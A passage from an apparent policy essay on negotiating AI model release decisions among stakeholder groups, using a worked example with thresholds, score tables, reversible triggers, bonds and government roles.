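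A cross-section of the public may not supply the missing view. Barnett and colleagues found that no significant demographic difference in ratings held across several kinds of harm, so a panel balanced by age, sex and race could still omit one side of the argument. Citizens' forums help most when the organisers also recruit people for their views or for what they stand to lose. For people who can't attend, someone can at least record a separate set of scores on their behalf and defend those scores.

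Finally, the developer has a conflict of interest, because it profits from a release and may also choose the futures, supply the scores and control the default. Dividing these roles would help. An outside body could control the thresholds and commission the tests, and the developer could choose among the options that pass. Sarma and colleagues point out that such testing requires trusted access to the model before release and the technical skill to assess it.

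### How a lab could proceed

Suppose the developer in the worked example expects to finish its next model in six months. It asks an outside body to run the process and announces what it will do if the groups don't agree, because that default affects how they bargain. The body invites the access and caution groups and appoints someone to represent the hospitals abroad.

The body next swaps the groups' forecasts and scores, as described earlier, to find out which disputes are factual. No study of misuse will lead the two groups to favour the same option, but evidence about competitors could change the caution group's choice between restricted release and the package. The body therefore focuses its research on competitors.

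Each group then records its threshold, with reasons, before anyone scores the options. Recording thresholds this early makes it harder, though not impossible, for groups to misstate them strategically. Suppose the access group names 45, and the caution group and the hospitals each name 50.

None of the original four options passes in all three futures. The funded package meets the access and caution groups' thresholds, but it scores exactly 50 for the caution group if misuse outpaces defence, and only 30 for the hospitals. To improve the package, the body adds a trigger that requires the developer to limit access to vetted organisations if misuse outpaces defence. The table shows the best results this plan could achieve, assuming the developer acts before much damage occurs.

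| Group | Threshold | Misuse outpaces defence | Defence keeps pace | Rival releases an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 45 | 45 | 78 | 73 |
| Caution | 50 | 65 | 70 | 62 |
| Hospitals abroad | 50 | 65 | 60 | 50 |

Every group reaches its threshold, though in two places the score only equals it. The developer has a reason to ignore the trigger, because the access group would score 68 instead of 45 if the model stayed widely available. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies file "if-then" plans for given scenarios and might put up bonds that they forfeit if they don't act. A bond would work here only if losing it outweighed those 23 points for the developer.

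Experts disagree about how automatic such a trigger should be. Mengesha wants commitments that companies can't easily escape under pressure. Sarma and colleagues are wary of trip wires because AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically. People also disagree about what it means when a system crosses a threshold.

One compromise is to automate only the steps that the developer can undo. If attacks using the model passed a stated number, access would narrow immediately and stay narrow for a month unless the outside body lifted the restriction. If the alarm was false, the access group would lose between 2 and 3 points averaged over a year. Publishing the weights can't be undone, so it would always require a new decision.

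The developer should then publish who lost and why. Under this plan, the access group loses 45 points relative to open release if misuse outpaces defence, 17 if defence keeps pace and 12 if a rival releases an equal model. The caution group loses at least 25, 15 and 3 points in the same three cases, relative to holding back. The developer would have to explain why it thought those losses were acceptable and name the evidence that would change its mind.

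The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Name the groups, including absent ones | Colorado water users show that one figure for a whole sector misleads; no test on an AI release |
| Separate factual from value disputes | Climate modellers have done it on a computer, without negotiators |
| Record thresholds before the scores | Only reasoning about incentives |
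| Search for new packages | Good results in simulations, and some real deals, such as the Lower Basin's in 2023 |
| Test options in many futures | In the fishery experiment, people who saw scenarios chose more robust strategies |
| Start with reversible steps and triggers | AI companies already write triggers into their safety policies; no test with opposed groups |
| Publish who lost and why | No direct evidence |

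### How a government could proceed

A government could follow most of the same steps and, unlike a company, it can also set the default for every developer, demand information about models and represent people who have no say in the decision. Its rules should refer to things outsiders can observe, such as the number of successful attacks. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

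If the government could also prevent every rival from releasing an equal model, it would eliminate the third future, the only one in which the caution group prefers the funded package to restricted release. The groups would then disagree about the two options in every remaining future. At thresholds of 40 both options would pass, so a minister would have to choose whose gain mattered more. A law that didn't reach foreign developers would leave the third future possible and give the caution group more reason to accept the package.

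Governments have their own stake in the choice between access and caution, as when an administration wants its AI industry to outpace China's. A new administration may also reverse the default. Letting an agency whose members serve fixed terms set the thresholds and tests would reduce this problem, though the people who appoint those members would still have influence. The default also affects whether parties will compromise, since the Colorado River states that expected an imposed plan to spare them had little reason to concede.

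Some preparations can begin before the dispute ends. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted quicker ways to identify the source of an attack, secure backup systems for essential services, and a response plan. These measures would protect people from models that rivals or foreign developers release, and reduce the harm the caution group fears from a wider release at home. The government would still have to decide who pays for them, and a developer that wants permission for a wider release is an obvious candidate.
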